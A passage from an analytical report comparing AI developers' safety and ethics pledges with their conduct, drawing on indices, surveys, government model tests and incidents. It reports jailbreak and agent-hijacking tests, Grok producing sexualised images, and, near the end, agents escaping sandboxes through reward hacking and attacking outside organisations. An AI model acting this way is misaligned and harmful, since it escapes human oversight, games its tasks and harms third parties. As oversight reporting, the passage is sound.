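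The order is different under "current harms". This area covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, military use and incident response, so it is closer to ethical commitments than the other areas are. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C-, just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta. Meta's poor record on children's safety counted against it.

#### Changes since December

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It had carried out more internal and external evaluations, and its framework had more detail on how its models might cause harm. xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

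Some grade changes may be smaller than they look. OpenAI scored 2.28, which was 0.02 short of keeping its C+, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05. The panel also gained a member, and the institute added indicators on military use and major incidents, so the two editions don't measure quite the same thing.

The survey also adds noise to the grades, because different companies answered it in different editions. In summer 2025 only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu did, according to the Future of Life Institute's record of responses. In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu answered, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't. xAI's grade fell in the 2026 edition, and its missing answers could account for part of the fall. But the experts also criticised, among other things, its thin testing and the use of its Grok model to make sexualised images of people, including minors.

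Other developers can also match the leading labs more easily in one respect, because the labs have lowered their own standards. The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause, as Anthropic had. Meta's promise had been among the stronger ones outside the leading labs at the end of 2025. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, and Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

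#### How far to trust the grades

The index grades a company's opinions as well as its conduct, and a company might fairly object to that. Five of the ten indicators under "information sharing" cover whether the company signed the EU code, adhered to the Seoul commitments, filed a Hiroshima report, answered the institute's own survey, and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The last is a policy position, and a developer could reject it and still test its models thoroughly. However, information sharing makes up only a sixth of the overall grade, and the gap between the leading labs and other developers is just as clear in risk assessment, which doesn't count signatures or endorsements.

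The scores may also be unfair to Chinese companies, which work under more binding rules and so have less reason to publish voluntary policies in the Western style. The Future of Life Institute tried to account for this by giving the experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each area. The experts gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for the regulation, but concluded that their marks for safety frameworks mostly reflected those rules rather than the companies' own initiative. That distinction is the right one for comparing voluntary commitments, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a model is safe.

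The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are true. It doesn't try to grade the protection of model weights directly because companies disclose so little about it. The survey at least gives companies a chance to report unpublished work, so those that ignored it have less reason to object to the result.

The index's limited coverage is a bigger problem for judging the wider industry. The institute chose companies mainly by how well their models did on Arena, a public leaderboard, and made sure to include North America, Europe and Asia. That leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver and G42, so the index has no newer result to compare with Microsoft's strong one for 2024.

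### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile a narrower index, which measures how much companies tell the public about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover topics from training data to the effects of a model in use. A company with a dangerous model could still score well by being open about it.

The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), covers 13 companies. The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. Without IBM, the average would be about 35.

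Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, with average transparency scores of about 75, 35 and 15. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, places all the leading labs in the middle of the ranking, along with Amazon and Meta. Only IBM gave enough detail for outside researchers to reproduce its training data, and only IBM let outsiders such as auditors see the data.

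Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. They more readily published tests of abilities and risks, which are closer to what the safety pledges cover. But they often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat those tests, and rarely involved third parties.

#### The fall from 58 to 40

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

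The newcomers explain only part of the fall. Without xAI and Midjourney, the two lowest scorers, the average is still about 45. It is hard to say how much of the rest is due to stricter marking. The companies' ranking is a better guide, because all companies in a given edition face the same questions. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. Stricter marking alone wouldn't obviously produce that reversal, so these two companies have probably become less open relative to the others, whatever happened across the industry.

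#### Who fills in the form

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven of them, including IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta, prepared their own transparency reports, and they did better than average. The researchers prepared the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

Anthropic or Mistral could therefore argue that the researchers missed something an employee would have found. This is quite possible, and it is a reason not to read much into a difference of a few points. But a company that wants a complete record can write its own report, as its competitors did. Companies willing to fill in a long form may also be more open to begin with.

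Developers of open models scored above average as a group, but Meta and DeepSeek both scored low. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what data went into it or who is using it. Companies that had signed the EU's code for general-purpose models tended to score slightly higher, Exame reports. The code might have caused this, though companies that were more open were probably also more willing to sign it.

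### Checking the Seoul commitments

Nobody seems to have scored the Seoul commitments promise by promise, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. The best available evidence is indirect. METR has counted the signatories that published a safety framework, and the AI Safety Index gives some idea of what seven of the twenty signatories have done since signing.

Mistral and Zhipu had still not published a framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. Both also got an F for risk assessment, which Seoul signatories had promised to carry out before deploying a model.

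Mistral did not answer the survey, so it may have done undisclosed tests. Zhipu answered and still reported little, which is stronger evidence that it hadn't done much.

xAI has a framework with numerical thresholds, but the experts thought the thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because the document doesn't clearly give anyone the authority to act on them.

The weakened promises to pause are another reason to doubt compliance, by the leading labs as much as by anyone else. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model has no exception for cases where competitors are less careful. One expert on the panel found that developers' frameworks now generally don't have to be applied strictly when competitors do nothing similar. That seems hard to reconcile with the promise, though a company could reply that it took competitors into account when it set its thresholds.

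Unlike the White House study, the index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that didn't. Outside the leading labs, the four signatories (Meta, Zhipu, xAI and Mistral) average 0.80, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign, average 0.67. Alibaba scored higher than two of the signatories, xAI and Mistral. Six companies are too few to prove anything, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed China's own commitments. The index also gives signatories some credit just for signing. Still, if the Seoul pledge had made a large difference to how these companies behave, the gap would probably be wider.

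### Where the rankings agree

The table shows the main companies that appear in at least two of the three exercises, plus Microsoft.

| Company | White House study, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency index, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | Middle of the ranking |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | Middle of the ranking |
| Google | 77% | C | Middle of the ranking |
| Microsoft | 73% | – | – |
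| Amazon | 67% | – | Middle of the ranking |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | 31 |
| IBM | 53% | – | 95 |
| DeepSeek | – | F | Low |
| Mistral | – | F | 18 |
| xAI | – | F | 14 |

The White House study and the Safety Index both rank the three leading labs highest, with Meta some way behind. xAI and Mistral are near the bottom of both ratings that include them. These results are fairly convincing because different people produced them using different questions. However, they all relied heavily on the same public documents, so a company that tests its models well but tells no one will score too low in every ranking.

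The scores disagree most clearly about IBM, which has by far the best transparency score but only 53% on the 2023 White House commitments, with no points for the security of its model weights. Companies earn points on the transparency index for explaining where their data came from, which the commitments barely cover. OpenAI is almost the reverse, ranking first on the commitments but scoring unremarkably on transparency. Neither company is simply more responsible than the other. A bank choosing a supplier might reasonably care more about IBM's strengths, while someone worried about biological weapons might care more about OpenAI's.

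Seven of the companies that signed at Seoul appear in none of the three studies: G42, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. G42's framework matches those of the leading labs by METR's count, but none of these researchers has checked whether G42 follows it.

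## Ethical commitments across the wider industry

The studies of conduct cover a few dozen companies. Thousands more build products on AI models or use AI to run their business, and for most of them ethical commitments matter more than safety commitments. Roughly a third of large companies have published ethical principles for AI. Far fewer have published evidence of procedures for applying them, such as assessing how a system affects people's rights.

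### What nearly 3,000 companies disclose

The largest sample comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the charity Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO. Its report, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers sampled more companies from sectors where they thought AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, and favoured the biggest companies within each sector. About 43% of the companies are in Asia, 27% in Europe (including the UK) and 20% in North America.

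A language model filled in a questionnaire for each company from its annual reports, policies and web pages. It entered an answer only where the company had stated something explicitly, and analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could correct or add to their entries, but the foundation thanks only 14 for actively sharing their practices. The results therefore describe what large companies publish about AI and may omit some of what they do.

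| What the company reports having | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any kind of impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to whoever is responsible | 15.4% |
| Policies to limit AI's harm to workers | 14% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
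| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Controls against bias | 9% |
| Human rights impact assessments | 7% |
| A register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |
| An outside advisory board on AI ethics | 0.8% |

An AI strategy may be mostly about cutting costs, so it isn't necessarily an ethical commitment. Thomson Reuters reports that 48% of the 1,000 companies in the initiative's earlier sample had AI strategies or guidelines, and that 71% of the companies with a strategy, or about a third of the whole sample, included principles such as "ethical" or "trustworthy".

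The 13% figure for governance frameworks also needs careful reading, because more than half of the companies that cite a framework cite the EU's AI Act, which is a law. A company that sells AI systems in Europe already has to follow the Act, so promising to follow it is not an additional commitment. (The foundation gives the figure as 28.7% in one place, but that must be a mistake, because only one sector scores that high.)

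Legal duties probably also explain part of the pattern in impact assessments, in which a company works out whom a system might harm and how. The most common kinds cover data protection (18% of companies) and privacy (14.5%), and European law already requires some of these. Only 7% of companies report assessing human rights impacts and 5% ethical impacts, areas where the law has mostly required less.

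Few companies report precautions against some of the most obvious risks. Of the 447 companies that say they use AI in human resources, 7.4%, or about 33, report consulting their diversity and inclusion staff on AI projects. Of the 9% of companies with controls against bias, only 2%, or about five companies in the whole sample, mention a third-party audit.

Not all of these companies sell AI, which makes the low figures less damning. Only a fifth are in information technology or communications, while almost a third are in energy, utilities or materials. A cement maker that uses AI to schedule its kilns may have no human rights question to assess. Technology companies disclose more. About 27% of information technology companies and 34% of communications companies say they adhere to a framework, compared with 3% in energy. Larger companies are also more likely to have an AI strategy (60% of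 those worth at least $50 billion, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion).

A few companies have made promises specific enough to check. The telecoms company Telus has said publicly that it won't use AI to generate images or art of Indigenous Peoples, after its Indigenous advisory council helped it identify the risk of stereotypes and inaccuracies. Finding such an image in a Telus advertisement would show that the company had broken its promise. The foundation found that many companies' protections for workers were too general to assess. It suggests that a company could promise an annual bias audit of any software that screens people, which would be much easier to check than a promise to protect employees from bias.

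### Technology companies with published principles

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact, uses a smaller sample closer to the AI industry. It assesses the disclosures of 200 of the most influential technology companies, including chipmakers, telecoms operators, software firms and online platforms.

The World Benchmarking Alliance found published AI principles at 33 companies in 2021, when it assessed fewer companies. Its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) records a rise to 52 in September 2023 and 71 a year later. The latest count is 77, or 39% of the companies assessed (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2026). Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. Adding those nine to 71 would give 80, so a few companies must also have dropped out of the count, perhaps because the list of companies or the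 criteria changed.

World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* gives the results for more demanding questions:

- 41 companies included respect for human rights in their principles.
- 38 had committed to a regional or international framework for AI.
- 24 explained how they governed AI internally.
- None showed that it had carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems.

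The last result seems to conflict with the 7% in the larger sample because the two studies apply different tests. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO counted companies that reported doing such assessments. The World Benchmarking Alliance required evidence, and found that companies claiming to do them rarely disclosed which systems they covered, which groups might be affected or what they found. Only Microsoft came close to meeting this standard, with an assessment it commissioned of technology licensed to law enforcement.

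There is a similar difference in oversight. In 2024 the World Benchmarking Alliance identified AI governance structures, such as ethics committees, at 41 companies. Only 24 companies meet expectations under the stricter test in its *Digital Inclusion Benchmark*. Few companies say who oversees AI risks, how they apply their principles from a system's design to its use, or how they involve people outside the company. In the larger sample, 40% of companies have board or committee oversight, but that share would probably be much lower under the same test.

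Companies without published principles include Oracle, Spotify, Uber and the chipmakers TSMC and SK Hynix. The omission seems more serious for Uber, whose software affects its drivers' work every day, than for TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs and has little say in how anyone uses them.

Investors have had some success in getting companies to publish AI principles. A coalition that the alliance convened in 2022 approached 44 technology companies, and 19 of them published their first principles within about a year and a half. Some said the coalition had prompted or sped up their decision. Others might have published anyway, since public attention to AI was growing fast. The coalition has since begun asking how companies apply their principles and has found the largest American cloud companies especially hard to engage.

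### What companies say in surveys

Survey results are much more favourable. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, includes a survey with the consultancy McKinsey in which the share of organisations that said they had no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. If the other 89% all have policies, that is about twice the share of companies in the largest sample that publish an AI strategy.

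Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) drew on about 500 organisations, and its respondents had responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. A company that employs nobody in such a role was unlikely to be in the sample. The survey also has no responses from China. The 11% comes from a question about the effects of responsible-AI policies, with having no policies as one possible answer, so it isn't a direct count of companies with policies.

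Even these organisations average just 2.3 on McKinsey's four-level scale, where level 2 means that a company is still integrating its practices and level 3 means that it has all the necessary ones in place. Only about a third reach level 3 in strategy or governance.

Fairness has also become less of a priority. In the latest survey, 30% of respondents considered equity and fairness a relevant risk, down from 34% a year earlier, and 22% were actively working to reduce it, down from 29%. Far more were working on inaccuracy (71%) and cybersecurity (61%), both of which can easily cost the company itself money.

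Self-reporting can at least pick up work that a company hasn't published. Respondents can also be frank. Among organisations that had experienced an AI incident, the share calling their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. (Only about 8% of organisations reported incidents, perhaps 40 in all, so the fall may represent about four organisations.)

A survey of company policies can't show whether anyone follows them. A regional office might buy a program that ranks job applicants and never tell head office. The compliance manager could then say in good faith that the company checks its AI tools for bias, even though the policy doesn't protect those applicants.

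### The Munich accord on elections

Some companies outside the safety pledges have signed pledges on single issues. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content, such as fake recordings of candidates, in that year's elections. Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 20 initial signatories, and the number later rose to 27.

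The leading labs all signed, as did Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Other signatories included the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs, the chip designer Arm, the security companies McAfee and Trend Micro, LG AI Research, and the social networks TikTok, Snap and X. This mix suits the problem better than a list of model developers would, since a voice company may help somebody make a fake recording and a social network may spread it. PBS reported at the time that the vague wording and lack of binding requirements had probably helped attract such a varied group.

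The signatories made eight commitments. They agreed to develop tools to prevent deceptive content or show where content came from, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive content on their platforms, and respond to it. They also agreed to share what they learned with other companies, be open with the public about their policies, work with civil society groups, and help educate voters.

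A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, reviewed what the companies had reported. Brennan Center for Justice's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on three opportunities to report:

- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to signatories, and 85% gave him some information.
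- The accord's own website published progress updates in September 2024, but fewer than half the companies supplied one.
- The Brennan Center wrote to all 27 in December 2024, and 12 replied.

Six companies answered all three times: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research. Anthropic did not, so on this measure two much less prominent developers did better than one of the leading labs. On average, companies addressed only about two-thirds of the eight commitments in a report.

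Some replies to Warner contained very little detail. X said that its safety teams "remain alert" to attempts to manipulate the platform but described no particular action. Stability AI cited its membership of an industry group but did not say what it had contributed. Google was more specific, citing election information panels and €25 million for media literacy and fact-checking.

The ratings measure reporting more than conduct. The Brennan Center for Justice's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers accepted companies' claims without checking them. Google's work on public education was rated "partially met" based on its website update but "met" based on its letter to Warner, because the letter gave more detail. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report. The reviewers did allow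 for differences between businesses, and didn't expect Arm to have a policy on deceptive posts.

Companies in the White House study could keep most of their promises without publishing anything, but the Munich signatories had promised to be open with the public, so any that reported nothing had arguably broken at least that commitment. However, the accord required no progress reports, set no common measures and gave outsiders no way to audit the signatories. The Brennan Center suggests that signatories to any future accord pay into a common fund for audits supervised by independent experts.

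The 2024 elections also don't establish whether the accord worked. The Brennan Center acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing the result of a major election that year. The companies' safeguards may have helped, or the threat may have been smaller than people feared.

### Child safety and intimate images

In April 2024, ten companies adopted principles for preventing the use of generative AI in child sexual abuse, which the child-protection charity Thorn had drawn up with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Stability AI, Civitai and Metaphysic. They agreed to keep abuse material out of their training data, check whether models can produce it before releasing them, maintain safeguards after release, and publish their progress.

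Civitai, a website where people share image models, and Metaphysic, which makes realistic digital faces, signed none of the White House or Seoul pledges. Civitai's signature is particularly useful because anyone can adapt an open-weight image generator and pass the new version on, beyond the control of the company that trained the original. Civitai can at least refuse to host versions built for abuse.

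In September 2024, the White House announced commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which means making or sharing sexual images, including AI fakes, without the consent of the person shown. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly, test their models to guard against producing such images, and remove nude images from training data where appropriate. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive of web pages many developers train on, promised only to source its data responsibly. Google was not one of these six organizations.

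The qualification "where appropriate" lets companies decide when there is good reason to train a model on nude images, as there might well be for a medical model. The commitment on training data still addresses the problem earlier than a filter does, which matters because users may find a way around a filter or, with an open-weight model, switch it off.

Neither pledge seems to have had an outside review like the Munich accord's. The signatories include specialised businesses such as Civitai, Metaphysic and Common Crawl, but one pledge has only ten signatories and the other six, which is very few for an industry of this size. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's broader assessment, 79% of the 200 technology companies scored zero on child rights, which includes online safety and protecting children's information.

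### Comparing companies with the leading labs

The leading labs have all published ethical principles of some kind. Google issued its AI principles and OpenAI its charter in 2018, and Anthropic has published a "constitution" of values for Claude. In the two large counts, roughly three or four in ten other big companies have done the same. Both samples favour large companies, so the share among smaller ones is probably lower.

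The leading labs' procedures for severe risks are well ahead of other developers', but their lead on ordinary harms is less clear. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that no company had shown a comprehensive human rights assessment, which presumably includes Google's parent, Alphabet. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven prominent models, three of them from the leading labs, had reported results on a set of public tests for bias, security, truthfulness and similar qualities. Most of these results had not been reported. Only Anthropic had reported more than two, for its model Claude Opus 4.5. The labs do run other tests internally, as Stanford HAI notes, but without shared tests customers can't easily compare the fairness of different companies' models.

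The labs' procedures also can't replace those of their customers. If OpenAI stops its models from producing sexual images of children, every product that relies on those models benefits. But OpenAI can't tell from its own tests whether a bank's loan tool turns down too many applicants from one neighbourhood. The bank would have to compare its decisions across neighbourhoods, but only 9% of companies in the largest sample report having any controls against bias.

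## Evidence from released models and reported incidents

Most of the evidence so far depends on what companies choose to publish. Tests of released models depend on it much less, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model without its developer's cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have run such tests and published the results. In their tests, Chinese open-weight models were easier to misuse than the leading labs' models. But the leading labs' detailed commitments didn't prevent some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

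### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, which is part of NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST summarised the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). When testers used a common "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents by planting instructions in the material the agents work on. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American ones to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

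DeepSeek released all three models after promising, in the Chinese commitments of December 2024, to red-team every release and take "appropriate safety measures" when open-sourcing its work. Safety measures that a well-known technique defeats nineteen times out of twenty are hard to call appropriate. The results don't prove that DeepSeek skipped the red-teaming, since it may have found the weakness and released the models anyway, which the commitments don't clearly forbid.

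Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did better with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls its safeguards mixed. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers tried public jailbreaks, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. However, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) but stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

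A third developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the two governments tested it together. The table shows the tests alongside the commitments each developer had signed.

| Test | Model and developer | Safety pledges the developer had signed | Compared with | Result on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Chinese commitments | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | 94% compliance under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% |
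| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Seoul and Chinese commitments | Recent Claude Opus models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | Mixed; weaker than American models, mostly stronger than Chinese ones |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | As above | Earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models (on ability only) | Safeguards rarely got in the testers' way |
| AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | None | GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models (on ability only) | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks |

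Zhipu, the Chinese developer that has signed the most commitments, has the best result. That fits the idea that commitments lead to better safeguards, but three companies are far too few to establish it, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is newer than most of the Chinese models in the comparison. Zhipu had not kept all its promises, however. It still hadn't published a safety framework, and CAISI notes that the company reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards, resistance to hijacking or ability to carry out cyberattacks.

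GLM-5.2 did worse in a private test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, where it refused none of the cyberattack or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, and the results probably differ because of how the tasks were worded. A request that states a criminal purpose is easier to recognise as malicious than a technical task that a security researcher might also set. Zhipu didn't answer questions from TechCrunch, which first reported SaferAI's results.

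### How far the tests can be trusted

CAISI is not a neutral party. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the DeepSeek results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking reflected the same priorities. It covered the model's abilities, its popularity and how closely its answers followed Chinese Communist Party positions, but not its safeguards against misuse.

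Still, an agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would hardly have reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. The British institute has less of a commercial stake in the outcome, and it also found that safeguards on Chinese open-weight models were easy to get past. (It isn't entirely independent evidence, since the two bodies work together.)

CAISI's test set-up matters more than its motives. In its July 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without extra filters. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that the DeepSeek test also used downloaded models. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's own apps may therefore be safer than these results suggest. But the set-up is right for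 judging an open-weight release, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can run it without the developer's filters. CAISI says its figures, if anything, overstate the safety of open-weight models, since someone with the weights can also remove the refusals trained into the model.

A larger problem is that every developer on one side of this comparison is Chinese and publishes its weights, while the American models on the other side are mostly closed and come from companies with detailed frameworks. Commitments, nationality and openness all vary together, so the tests can't separate their effects. The American models in the 2025 test did include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, which suggests that open weights don't necessarily lead to weak refusals. A fair test of commitments would compare, say, Mistral with Cohere, or Microsoft with Amazon. None of these government reports does that,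 so they don't show whether Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, releases models with weaker safeguards than companies that did publish one.

The safeguards on closed models can fail too. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of dangerous request, in both xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google has a much fuller safety framework than xAI, but this evidence suggests that people could get past the safeguards on either company's model.

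### What Chinese developers publish with their models

DeepSeek, Zhipu and the other Chinese signatories promised to disclose each model's risks as well as its abilities. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for the specific model in only 31 cases, and only nine of those were available by launch day. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure at all (The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*).

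The figures suggest widespread breaches of the Chinese commitments, which at least seven of the nine companies had signed, but they are a slightly unfair measure. They go back to 2021, more than three years before the companies made the commitments, and presumably count many minor versions that nobody would expect to have a full report. SemiAnalysis also gives no equivalent figure for American developers, who have published safety reports for some of their major models but not necessarily for every small one. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a top text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, since safety reports matter most for top models. The companies may have run such tests privately.

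Later in 2026, several Chinese companies became more careful about what they released. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Zhipu ran security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

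Moonshot had signed no safety pledge, and the pledges Alibaba and Tencent had signed didn't require them to hold anything back. The more likely cause is pressure from the Chinese government, which in October proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Zhipu's reviews came before that proposal, so the threat of a ban can't fully explain the companies' actions. These companies acted on a severe risk that their written commitments barely mention, so counting signed pledges would not capture what they did.

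### xAI's framework and Grok's images

xAI is an unusual case because it signed an ambitious pledge and its conduct since then is fairly easy to follow. At Seoul it promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reports that the watchdog group The Midas Project found that the company had missed it. METR's count of frameworks includes xAI's from early 2025 onwards, which shows how generous it is to count documents: for months, xAI had fulfilled the pledge with a text that it had itself called unfinished.

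Grok, xAI's chatbot, has caused direct harm. Çelebi's article, from May 2025, mentioned a report that Grok would remove the clothing from photos of women if users asked. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X, where Grok has an account, after what it called "deeply concerning" reports that people were using Grok to make and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children.

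The company put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a statement from X's safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Punishing users afterwards would not have stopped Grok from producing the images. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* (October 2026), Reuters later tested Grok and found that it still made sexualised images of people, even when the reporters said that the people hadn't consented. By October 2026, SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had blocked British users of the separate Grok app from generating or viewing pornography and stopped its "companion" characters from having sexually explicit conversations.

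As of its October update, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had failed in its legal duties. It had gathered evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report such content and how X responded to reports. The investigation concerns X's duties as a platform, so even a finding against X wouldn't settle whether xAI had tested Grok properly.

The safety commitments xAI had signed did not protect the people in the photos, but xAI probably did not break a specific promise. The Seoul commitments address severe risks, and xAI's framework concentrates on weapons and loss of control. xAI did not sign the 2024 pledges on child abuse material and intimate images, which would have committed it to test its models for this problem. The incident is therefore one of the better examples of a weak commitment accompanied by a weak safeguard.

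X has made at least one promise that outsiders can check. In May 2026 it promised to review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content from British users within 24 hours on average, and to give Ofcom figures every quarter. X's first figures show that it met the target, and Ofcom is checking them against its own tests. The regulator still doubts that X takes down enough of the illegal material, which a target for review speed does not measure.

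### When the leading labs' models got out

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had evaded security controls during tests and attacked outside websites. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. They broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to complete their task. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI identified "reward hacking" as a main cause, which is when an agent finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers intended. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had a similar breach.

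OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had frameworks with all nine elements on METR's list, but none of those elements is about keeping a model contained during testing. The incidents happened during the sort of testing the companies had promised to do. A developer that tested less would have had fewer chances for this kind of accident, but it would also have learned less about what its models could do.

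Professional testers have had the same trouble. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out the most they can do. Outside evaluation is still the best check on a company's claims, but it evidently needs safeguards too.

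The Chinese developers' record looks cleaner, though perhaps only because less is known. Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, said in August that Kimi K3 had left a test environment AISI had developed. The model didn't attack anyone else's systems. Colville reviewed Chinese companies' technical papers and found accounts of agents that had exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed and, in some cases, crashed the company's own systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming an outside organisation.

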